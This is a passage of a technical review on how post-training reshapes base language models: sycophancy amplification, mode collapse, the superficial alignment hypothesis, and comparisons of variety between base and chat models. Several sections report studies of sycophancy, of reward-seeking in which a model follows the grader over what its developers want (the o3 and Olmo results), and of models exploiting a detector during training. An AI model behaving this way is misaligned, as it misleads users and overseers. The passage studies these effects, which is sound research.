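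If two correct answers earn the same reward, their ratio stays where the base model put it. An answer that was 100 times rarer remains 100 times rarer, and would need an extra $4.6/\beta$ points of reward to become equally likely. The argument therefore holds only if the pressure is high relative to the gaps in reward or the base model is already lopsided. With a strong KL penalty and a varied base model, the optimum stays varied.

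*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every reply that the base model could write keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but it would still hold if rambling had a probability of 0.00008, and someone using the model would never notice the difference between that and zero. The comparisons of base and chat models cover measured losses of variety.

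### When agreement with the user rises

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as the probability that a model endorses a false belief that its user has expressed or implied. Their main theorem applies to any measurable property of a reply, which they write as $g(x,y)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

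The property becomes more common exactly when, among the base model's own replies, it goes together with a high exponential weight. For a yes-or-no property such as agreement, with base probability $p$, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. In the muscle example, $0.21 \times (7.39 - 2.05)/3.65 = 0.31$, which is the rise from 0.30 to 0.61. When the pressure is weak, it is enough to compare average rewards: sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than the others.

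"The others" need not all be corrections. Suppose that agreement scores 1, correction scores 1.1 and rambling still scores −1. At $\beta = 1$, agreement rises from 0.30 to 0.34 even though it scores lower than correction, because it gains some of the probability that rambling loses. So if a chat model agrees with false beliefs more often than its base model, that alone does not prove that labellers favoured agreement over correction.

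The averages can also mislead when optimisation pressure is strong, because exponential weights depend heavily on rare high scores. In a counterexample adapted from the same work, every agreeing reply scores 1, while one correction in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0. Agreement has a much higher average score, and at $\beta = 1$ it still becomes slightly more likely. At $\beta = 2$, the few corrections that score 5 have so much weight that agreement becomes much less likely.

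Rare replies can cause harm in the same way. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model that almost always writes good replies, with a reward model that overrates the few bad ones. If one reply in a thousand is bad and the reward model scores it 2 points too high relative to the good ones, bad replies make up 0.7% of the output at $\beta = 1$ and 96% at $\beta = 5$. Checking a few hundred typical replies beforehand would probably reveal nothing wrong. Enough optimisation pressure can therefore make even a very rare reply dominant. Shapira and colleagues remark that amplification all but disappears when the base model is confident and $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, but this holds only under moderate pressure.

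### From labellers' bias to the reward

Optimisation can amplify a bias but cannot create one, so Shapira and colleagues look for its origin in the labellers' comparisons. They take the pairs that compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one, and average the log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing reply over those pairs. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the labellers, the learned reward favours agreement if and only if this average is positive. When the fit is imperfect, this still holds as long as the bias is large compared with the error.

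Average log-odds can favour one kind of reply even when another wins more comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies win 60% of their comparisons, while the rest are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. A tally of how often labellers choose the flattering answer could therefore give the wrong prediction of which behaviour the reward favours.

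Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Given the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but they do not test this. If they are right, training on users' ratings of their own chats would be riskier than training on strangers' ratings.

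They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the muscle example at $\beta = 1$, this comes to 1.28. Agreement then stays at exactly 0.30, correction rises to 0.66 and rambling falls to 0.04. Of all the distributions that are no more sycophantic than the base model, this one is closest to ordinary RLHF. It does not reduce sycophancy below the base model's level.

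The penalty is hard to apply. It requires a detector that recognises agreement, including implicit agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. It also requires knowing which of the user's beliefs are false, since penalising agreement with true ones would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

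### Do real reward models favour agreement?

To find out how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, as in the muscle example. In others the user responded to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers generated 128 replies to each prompt, half with instructions to support the user's view without correcting it and half with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

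The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on about 30–40% they gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. That share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts. It was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

The researchers then tested whether these gaps predicted behaviour. They applied best-of-N to a different model, trained only with SFT. As $N$ grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A version of that model trained further with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

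The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism, because the same reward model pushed behaviour in opposite directions on the two sets of prompts, as the theory predicts. The PPO result is weaker evidence because it compares only one pair of models. The figure of 30–40% is also uncertain, because replies written under an instruction to be supportive may sound warmer or more assured, and the reward models may have been scoring that style. Some of the prompts are also odd. One asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a clear case of a false belief.

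### Training that never reaches the optimum

The formula describes perfect optimisation over all possible distributions, for one prompt at a time. Real training adjusts parameters that all prompts share, learns from a limited number of samples and stops early. Some of it uses no KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) still treats the formula as a reasonable model of such training, because the model starts at the base distribution and rarely trains long enough to move far from it. This is a reasonable argument for the general picture, but it leaves the effective $\beta$ unknown.

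The path that training takes can matter as well. Suppose that two correct answers earn 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the correct answers at 5 to 3 whatever the value of $\beta$. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens when a simple model climbs the gradient of expected reward alone. The log-ratio of two answers then changes at the rate

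$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the advantage $a$ is an answer's reward minus the current average. The average here is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The ratio grows at a rate of $0.10 - 0.06 = 0.04$, and the more common answer pulls ahead although it is no better.

In this example, the drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because both advantages shrink towards zero. Training that stops in time could therefore keep both answers, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. Collapse did occur in their experiments with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. On a grid with four equally good peaks, the trained model put most of its probability on one. Dividing each reward by the outcome's current frequency restored all four.

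Other evidence suggests that a behaviour's frequency affects how fast it grows. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour gains weight under GRPO in proportion to its prevalence times its average advantage, which matches the terms in Sinha and colleagues' equation. A related equation uses the spread of rewards in the model's output after SFT to predict how much each component of the reward will improve. With one constant fitted on a single run, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

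Rare but better replies do worse than the formula implies. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested models on decision games in which a familiar action, using a key, usually worked, but switching to a hammer sometimes worked better. When the models tried switching often enough, reinforcement learning taught them when to do it and closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible play. When they rarely switched, training kept rewarding the key and cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. Similarly, if a model hardly ever corrects a certain false belief, a higher reward for correcting it may achieve little, because training seldom samples a correction to reward.

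Some newer methods have a different optimum. Nicolicioiu and colleagues study self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been given a correct answer. The copy assigns higher probability to answers similar to the one it was given, which is usually a common one, so common answers become more likely relative to equally correct rare ones, even at the optimum. In a toy problem with two equally good regions, GRPO with any KL penalty kept both, while self-distillation collapsed to one however strong the penalty was.

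### Which traits spread during training

The covariance theorem has the same form as the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with fitness divided by average fitness. Here, fitness is $e^{\beta r}$. A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself if it tends to occur in replies that do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on an action's quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between quality and a trait that earned no reward. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not change.

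A mannerism can therefore become more common in a chat model's replies even if labellers have no preference for it. If the more helpful replies also happen to be more effusive, training the model to be more helpful will also make it more effusive.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which the model works out what will be rewarded and does that. Intuitively, a general strategy earns reward in more tasks than a narrow habit does. In conversation, pleasing whoever judges the reply could be such a strategy. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training can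 similarly make reward-seeking dominant, even when it starts out very rare.

The evidence from trained models is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes them seek reward. Apollo Research and OpenAI had earlier taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another, and found that versions with more reinforcement learning followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make every model seek reward.

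## Comparing base and chat models word by word

Under the exponential formula, an ideally trained chat model only reweights replies that its base model could already write. To test how far this holds for real models, researchers give a base model and its chat version the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each next word. The comparison gives evidence about whether post-training teaches a model much that is new or mostly changes its style.

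### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that further training only shows it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means training a model to follow instructions and answer like an assistant. If they are right, a small number of good examples should be enough for this training.

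"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a chat model made by training LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples totalling about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples were questions and answers from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They used supervised fine-tuning alone, without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Crowdworkers compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 automatically generated examples.

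The best evidence for the hypothesis concerns conversation. LIMA could hold a coherent dialogue over several turns even though none of its 1,000 training examples was one, and adding just 30 handwritten dialogues greatly improved this ability. It was less consistent on safety. With 13 training examples of refusing harmful requests, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

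"Superficial" can mean that the change takes little data, that it affects few words, that it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, or that it happens only in the last steps of the computation. LIMA is good evidence that the change takes little data. It is weaker evidence that knowledge stays unchanged, because people's preferences between replies depend partly on style, and it does not address the other two meanings.

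### Where the two models choose different tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a question to the chat model and let it write a reply, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position in the reply, give the base model the question and the reply up to that point.
3. Rank the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities, and find the rank of the token that the chat model chose.
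4. Count the position as unshifted if the rank is first, marginal if it is second or third, and shifted if it is lower.

When the chat version of Llama-2-7b answered 1,000 questions, 77.7% of its tokens were also the base model's first choice and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Tokens outside the top three were counted as shifted. Two other pairs of models of about the same size had similarly few shifted tokens, at 5–7%. In a reply about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all the base model's first choices. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. Lin and colleagues also noticed that chat models often added words encouraging the user to ask more questions. The differences were largest at the start of a reply. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choices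 were, on average, ranked better than fifth in the base model's list.

The results support the idea that changing the training objective affects few words and that the facts come from the base model. But the models tested were small and dated from 2023, before developers put so much effort into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The method also has the base model predict each token from the chat model's preceding text instead of its own. If the 22.3% of tokens where the models disagree were spread evenly, a base model writing on its own would depart from the chat model's reply at the fourth or fifth token on average, but the disagreements cluster near the start. Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability. If "Thank" is the most likely token for both models, the position counts as unshifted even if the base model gives it a probability of 0.30 and the chat model gives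 it 0.99. The chat model's replies can therefore vary much less across repeated samples even when the ranks mostly agree.

### A prompt in place of training

If base models already have the knowledge and lack only the style, a prompt might supply the style. Lin and colleagues wrote one, called URIAL, with a description of a helpful and honest assistant followed by three sample questions and answers. It is 671 words long, while Askell and colleagues' prompt of fourteen conversations is about 4,600. One sample question asks about types of renewable energy, another how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the third how best to torture a friend who stole some money. The answers open by engaging with the question, usually continue with a numbered list, and end with a short summary. The answer about torture comforts the user and suggests better ways to handle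 the theft.

OpenAI's models scored the replies out of five for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90 with a minimal prompt and 4.33 with URIAL, close to the chat version's 4.47. With URIAL, the larger Llama-2-70b scored slightly higher than its chat version (4.74 to 4.67), and Mistral-7b scored higher than its tuned version (4.63 to 4.44).

Most of the gain came from the style of the examples. When the sample answers were plain, Llama-2-7b averaged only 3.18. Its factuality score also rose, from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL, even though the prompt contained no facts about most of the questions. Perhaps the fuller style drew out more of what the model had learned, or perhaps the judge scored well-presented answers more leniently. Lin and colleagues modelled the sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so an OpenAI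 judge may have favoured answers in that style. Human judges agreed with the automatic judgements in 87.8% of comparisons, but they may also prefer tidy lists.

URIAL is strong evidence that a base model can reply as a good assistant would without changing its parameters. Whether it does so by taking on a character is a question about its internal workings. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training rather than prompting alone.

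### How a few tokens redirect a reply

Changing the probabilities of a small share of tokens can greatly change the probability of a whole reply, because the reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the base and chat models assign the same probabilities to 195 tokens (97.5%) of a 200-token reply, and the chat model raises the probability of each of the other five from 0.01 to 0.5. The chat model is then $50^5$, or about 310 million, times as likely to write the whole reply, which the base model would almost never produce.

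In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) had a large base model write an answer, but a much smaller chat model supplied the next word whenever the base model's most probable token fell below a set probability. The small model wrote only about 10% of the tokens.

In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 are called back, so 17 are not. Llama-2-70b, a base model, answered 21 without any working. With help from a small chat model, the reply began "Sure, I'd" and later included "So, let's", which led the base model to reason step by step and get the right answer. Across eleven benchmarks, Llama-2-70b scored 33.8% alone and 57.9% with help from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which scored 42.5% by itself. The chat version of Llama-2-70b scored 56.7%.

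The most striking result came from a task of joining the last letters of several words. The base model Gemma-2-27b got 6.7% right and a small chat model got 4.7%, but together they got 86%. The base model probably failed in some cases because it didn't follow the instruction at all, so its score understates what it could do.

These results support the claim that much of the ability was already in the base model, since the small chat model could not have supplied it. They also show that changing a few words can have a large effect. A phrase like "So, let's" would count as stylistic in a list of shifted tokens, yet here it determined whether the answer was correct.

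### Predicting text that people wrote

Lin and colleagues compared base and chat models on replies the chat model wrote. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, compared them on about 80 million words of existing text, including web pages, books, code and academic papers. Perplexity per word rose from 9.9 for Llama-2-7B to 13.9 for its chat version, and from 9.8 for OLMo-2-7B to 12.8 for a version trained with DPO. For Llama, a typical word therefore received about 29% less probability after post-training. By comparison, moving from the 7-billion to the 13-billion-parameter base model lowered perplexity by only about one point.

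The two findings are compatible because the KL penalty in RLHF is averaged over the chat model's own replies. The penalty discourages replies to which the base model assigns very low probability, but it does not directly preserve predictions of text that the chat model would not write. A chat model can therefore stay close to its base model on its own replies while getting worse at predicting other text.

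Tjuatja and Neubig also looked for kinds of text where the chat version did better. For each word, they combined a numerical representation of the word in its context with the probabilities from the two models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on this data and used it to find groups of similar words that one model predicted better. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks data down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the Llama comparison, the chat version was better at predicting 17 of the 26 groups, although its overall score was worse. Both chat versions were better at conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions. For example, the OLMo chat version was better at completing "have a word with". Llama's base version was better at source attributions and the formatting of archives.

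The number of groups does not show how much text each one covers, and another language model wrote most of their labels. Still, the results are consistent with a change of objective, as the models became more specialised in conversation and worse at predicting text in general. This counts against the idea that post-training affects few words, at least outside an assistant's replies. It does not show that the models lost knowledge, because a chat model may predict an archive entry badly only because it gives a different style higher probability, and still be able to answer questions about the contents.

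### Training small models on conversations

Published chat models have usually been through several kinds of training, which makes it hard to tell what the conversations contributed. Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Oracle Has Spoken*, isolated this contribution by applying only SFT to Pythia base models of five sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used 10,000 conversations from each of the Dolly, Open Assistant and ShareGPT datasets.

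Tuning affected turn-taking far more than model size did. With GPT-4 as the grader, the largest base model averaged 1.8 for turn-taking before tuning and 7.3 after. A tuned model with 410 million parameters averaged 5.1, higher than an untuned model about 17 times its size. The tuned models' scores still rose with size, but most of the gain came by 1.4 billion parameters. The average score on general benchmarks fell slightly after tuning. These results support the hypothesis that a modest amount of dialogue data produced conversational behaviour without adding general ability.

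It is less certain what the marks measured. GPT-4 gave separate marks for turn-taking, recognising the user's intention, structuring a reply and keeping track of what words refer to, but these correlated with one another at 0.90 or higher, so it may have been giving one overall impression four times. Two simple counts, the variety of words within a reply and its overlap with the prompt, accounted for about half of the variation in the turn-taking marks, so part of what looked like a new conversational skill was that the models had stopped repeating themselves.

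One score, groundedness, fell from 0.87 to 0.63 for the largest model. It measures how far a reply draws on background text supplied with the question. Only some of the prompts included such text, and Chen and colleagues could not fully explain the drop. Still, it suggests that a reply can become more conversational while making less use of the information the user provided.

### How many bytes the change takes

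Much of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of terms like "knowledge" and "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

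Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use them. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but it can be no longer than any program that works. Researchers built programs that contained a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a small set of extra parameters. LIMA's examples and URIAL's prompt can therefore be compared on the same scale, as different ways to write a short program.

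On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised OLMo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a single photograph in a standard image dataset, raised it to 78.4%. Larger programs brought no substantial improvement.

The researchers then compared checkpoints from before and after post-training. The pre-trained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself, to reach its best score of 58.4% on the same maths problems. After post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. OLMo 3 7B showed a similar contrast, though its base version needed only about 600 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude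 that pre-training makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. The post-training data included the training sets for these problems and for a test of instruction-following, which could explain part of the effect.

This is the clearest support for the claim that the change takes little information. The change can still have a large effect, since a few hundred bytes more than doubled a model's score. The tasks, such as maths and translation, had checkable answers, and none measured how well a model supports someone in a conversation.

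Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), and Lambert in his book on RLHF, had objected that a few examples are not enough. They took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after a small amount of tuning, and found that on many tasks it keeps improving. The new definition answers this objection by including a target score, since reaching 78% may take little information even if reaching 95% takes a great deal. But this makes the hypothesis more modest: good performance often takes little information, and post-training may still add a good deal beyond that. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning abilities may be less superficial than earlier comparisons of tokens suggested.

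Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter test of superficiality, which allows only the model's output layer to change. Maths reasoning failed this test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also got poor results with this method, but they see no reason to define "superficial" by what one layer can do. Still, the failure suggests that post-training affects more than the last steps of the computation.

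### Where in the network the change happens

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which computes an internal representation of every token. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) examines whether post-training changes these representations or the way the model uses them to answer a question. The study covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions.

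The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal states as input, and they separated the two kinds of text well in every model. The models' own answers were much worse. Laubrock scored them by how often a model leaned more towards "AI" for a randomly chosen AI text than for a randomly chosen human text, so that 50% is chance, and converted the result to a scale called $d'$. On textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B fell from the equivalent of 88% to 68% after post-training. The average drop across the six model families was 0.34 on the $d'$ scale, which near chance is like falling from 60% to 50%. Scores fell in 14 of 18 comparisons.

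By contrast, post-training improved how well Apertus, a Swiss model, judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Given a true and a false statement of this kind, the base version leaned more towards "true" for the true one only 27% of the time, because it tended to ignore the "not". After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it ranked the pair correctly essentially every time. Probes could recover the correct answer from the model's activations almost perfectly both before and after SFT.

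To find which layers were responsible for the change, Laubrock built hybrids with the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model scored the equivalent of 62% and the SFT version 49%. Replacing the first 8 of the SFT version's 32 layers with those from the base model raised its score to 66%, while the reverse swap lowered the base model's score to 36%. The early layers were therefore responsible for the effect in Apertus, as they were in OLMo 2. For negated statements, the middle layers were responsible. The hybrids sometimes scored above or below both originals, so combining layers from two versions has effects of its own. For these two tasks, Laubrock built hybrids only from Apertus and OLMo 2.

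A finer experiment swapped internal states between the two versions of the model at particular positions in the prompt. Halfway through the network, swapping the states at the text's positions did not change the authorship judgements, while swapping those at the question and the cue to answer transferred the whole difference between the versions. Post-training had mostly changed how the model used its representation of the text when answering. In OLMo 2, however, SFT also changed how the model represented a negated statement.

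Laubrock regards this as partial support for the hypothesis. The information the models represented about a text stayed largely intact, which fits the claim about knowledge. But the change went beyond the last steps of the computation and the format of the answer, and it made some judgements much better and others worse.

The direction seems to depend on the training data. The SFT data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but a search found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements on news articles to a sample of OLMo 2's training conversations. The resulting model scored the equivalent of 94% on a separate set of newspaper texts, compared with 48% for a model trained without the judgements. On students' chat messages, it scored 34%, compared with 51% without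 them, because the features that mark AI writing in news can indicate human writing in casual messages. This small addition changed what the model concluded from the same information, and whether the change helped depended on how closely the new texts resembled the examples.

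## Comparing the range of answers and the likeness to human behaviour

A token-by-token comparison follows a single reply, so it cannot show how much a model's answers vary when many people ask the same question. Researchers measure variety by sampling many replies to each prompt. They measure likeness to human behaviour by giving a model the record of an experiment and checking how well it predicts each participant's next choice. Most of these studies find less variety or likeness after post-training, though part of the loss is the removal of errors.

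### Sixteen answers to each prompt

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These were the base model, three checkpoints from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, three from the Instruct line, which answers directly, and six called RL-Zero. The Think and Instruct lines went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while the RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The 15 tasks included summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values, typically with 500 prompts each. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt and removed the Think models' reasoning so that only final answers counted.

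A separate network represented the meaning of each reply as a list of numbers. The distance between two replies is 0 if their representations match and close to 1 if they are unrelated. The average distance over all pairs of replies to a prompt fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The Vendi score, an effective number of distinct answers, is 1 if all 16 replies are the same and 16 if all are unrelated. Fifteen copies of one answer plus one unrelated answer would score about 1.3. The average score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

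The wording did not narrow as the meaning did. On story prompts, a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the Think line, while the distance in meaning between replies fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model may have scored low on wording partly because it repeated itself. Even so, someone comparing two of the chat model's replies could easily notice the different phrasing and miss that the content was nearly the same.

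### Where the variety went

| Change in variety, as % of the base model's | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines used the same three methods and ended with about the same variety, but lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Think's SFT examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost variety, and recovered a median of 40% of that loss. The two lines also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

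In theory, reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers, yet RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety, perhaps because its training stopped far from the optimum. It also gained much less in quality than Think and Instruct. On grade-school maths problems, the RL-Zero models got 50–61% right on the first attempt, while Think got 93% and Instruct 80%. On these problems, reinforcement learning did reduce the Instruct model's variety, by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety.

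The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first, and concluded that variety did not recover. This holds on most tasks other than summarisation, where their detailed figures don't fit it well. For Reddit posts, the distance between the final model's summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. Summaries of news articles became much worse without reasoning, so some of the recovered variety may come from mistakes.

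### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, but this loss of variety is not a drawback. To separate it from a real loss, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 replies and once over the correct ones only. For example, if variety falls by 0.10 over all replies and by 0.06 over the correct ones, then 60% of the loss comes from correct answers becoming less varied.

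The share depended heavily on the task. It was 83% for instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit, and 57–64% for maths. On two sets of programming problems it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the variety lost there was wrong code.

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, but this helps less when a model's right answers vary less. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's score on grade-school maths by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. Much of that difference is because the Think model was already right 93% of the time, but near-identical answers also add little information. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

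The final Think and Instruct models wrote less varied stories than the base model, but an AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred their stories in over 97% of comparisons. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. RL-Zero kept all the variety but won only half its comparisons. The chat model is clearly better for someone who wants one good story, but it may not be for a teacher whose thirty pupils all use it for the same assignment. The 97% figure also depends on the AI judge's preferences, and on comparing typical replies from each model rather than the best of the base model's more varied ones.

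The loss of variety matters more when a question has no right answer. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested moral and political topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from this figure which points of view disappeared, or whether any did.

### Sameness that a prompt can produce

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that base models already have these preferred answers and that tuning only brings them out. They asked base models to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 8B's answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, the model called time a river in 87% of its answers. Other base models settled on a thief.

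The researchers then trained Llama on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about time, and it again developed a favourite comparison for most topics. When they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. With five to seven copies of the example, it began comparing time to a sandwich. Tuning can therefore introduce a new preferred answer, but strengthening an existing one seems to take much less data.

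This agrees with the reweighting formula, but the loss of variety is still real, because a base model gives varied answers under some prompts, while a chat model's users nearly always interact with the Assistant. The evidence is also narrow, as it covers only metaphors on five topics.

Post-training may reduce the variety of answers more in larger models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger Qwen and Llama base models gave more varied output than smaller ones, but that larger post-trained models gave less varied output than smaller ones. Training on more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples reduced variety further. Larger models may lose more variety because they fit these examples more closely.

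### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default matters less if users can ask for something else. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether users still can after one-sided training. The questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they used SFT to train one copy of each model (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) towards each end. At intervals they asked new questions, some worded neutrally and others with an instruction to answer from one side.

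With neutral wording, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, including those on work and family, topics the training had left out. The researchers call this default collapse. Steerability, their term for the ability to follow an instruction to take either side, started high and declined during training. When it failed, the models gave the trained answer whichever side the instruction named. RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini had similar effects, and a larger β made them worse after the same number of steps.

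Such a failure could mean that the model can't identify the other side's answer, or that it can but refuses to give it. To find out, Dierking and colleagues described one side and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the right answer, and only a small share of the failures looked like refusal.

They then took the final Llama checkpoints, where both abilities were close to zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that the original training had made the knowledge hard to use rather than erased it. However, the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one may have helped with the other. The multiple-choice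 test may also exaggerate the loss, since some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately used a one-sided training signal in these experiments, whereas real post-training combines many aims. They do not claim that their results describe deployed chatbots.

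They also propose a way to control the default. Developers choose a target share $q(s)$ for each point of view $s$, and training adds a penalty for departing from it. If ordinary RLHF would give each view the share $p(s)$, the new optimum is

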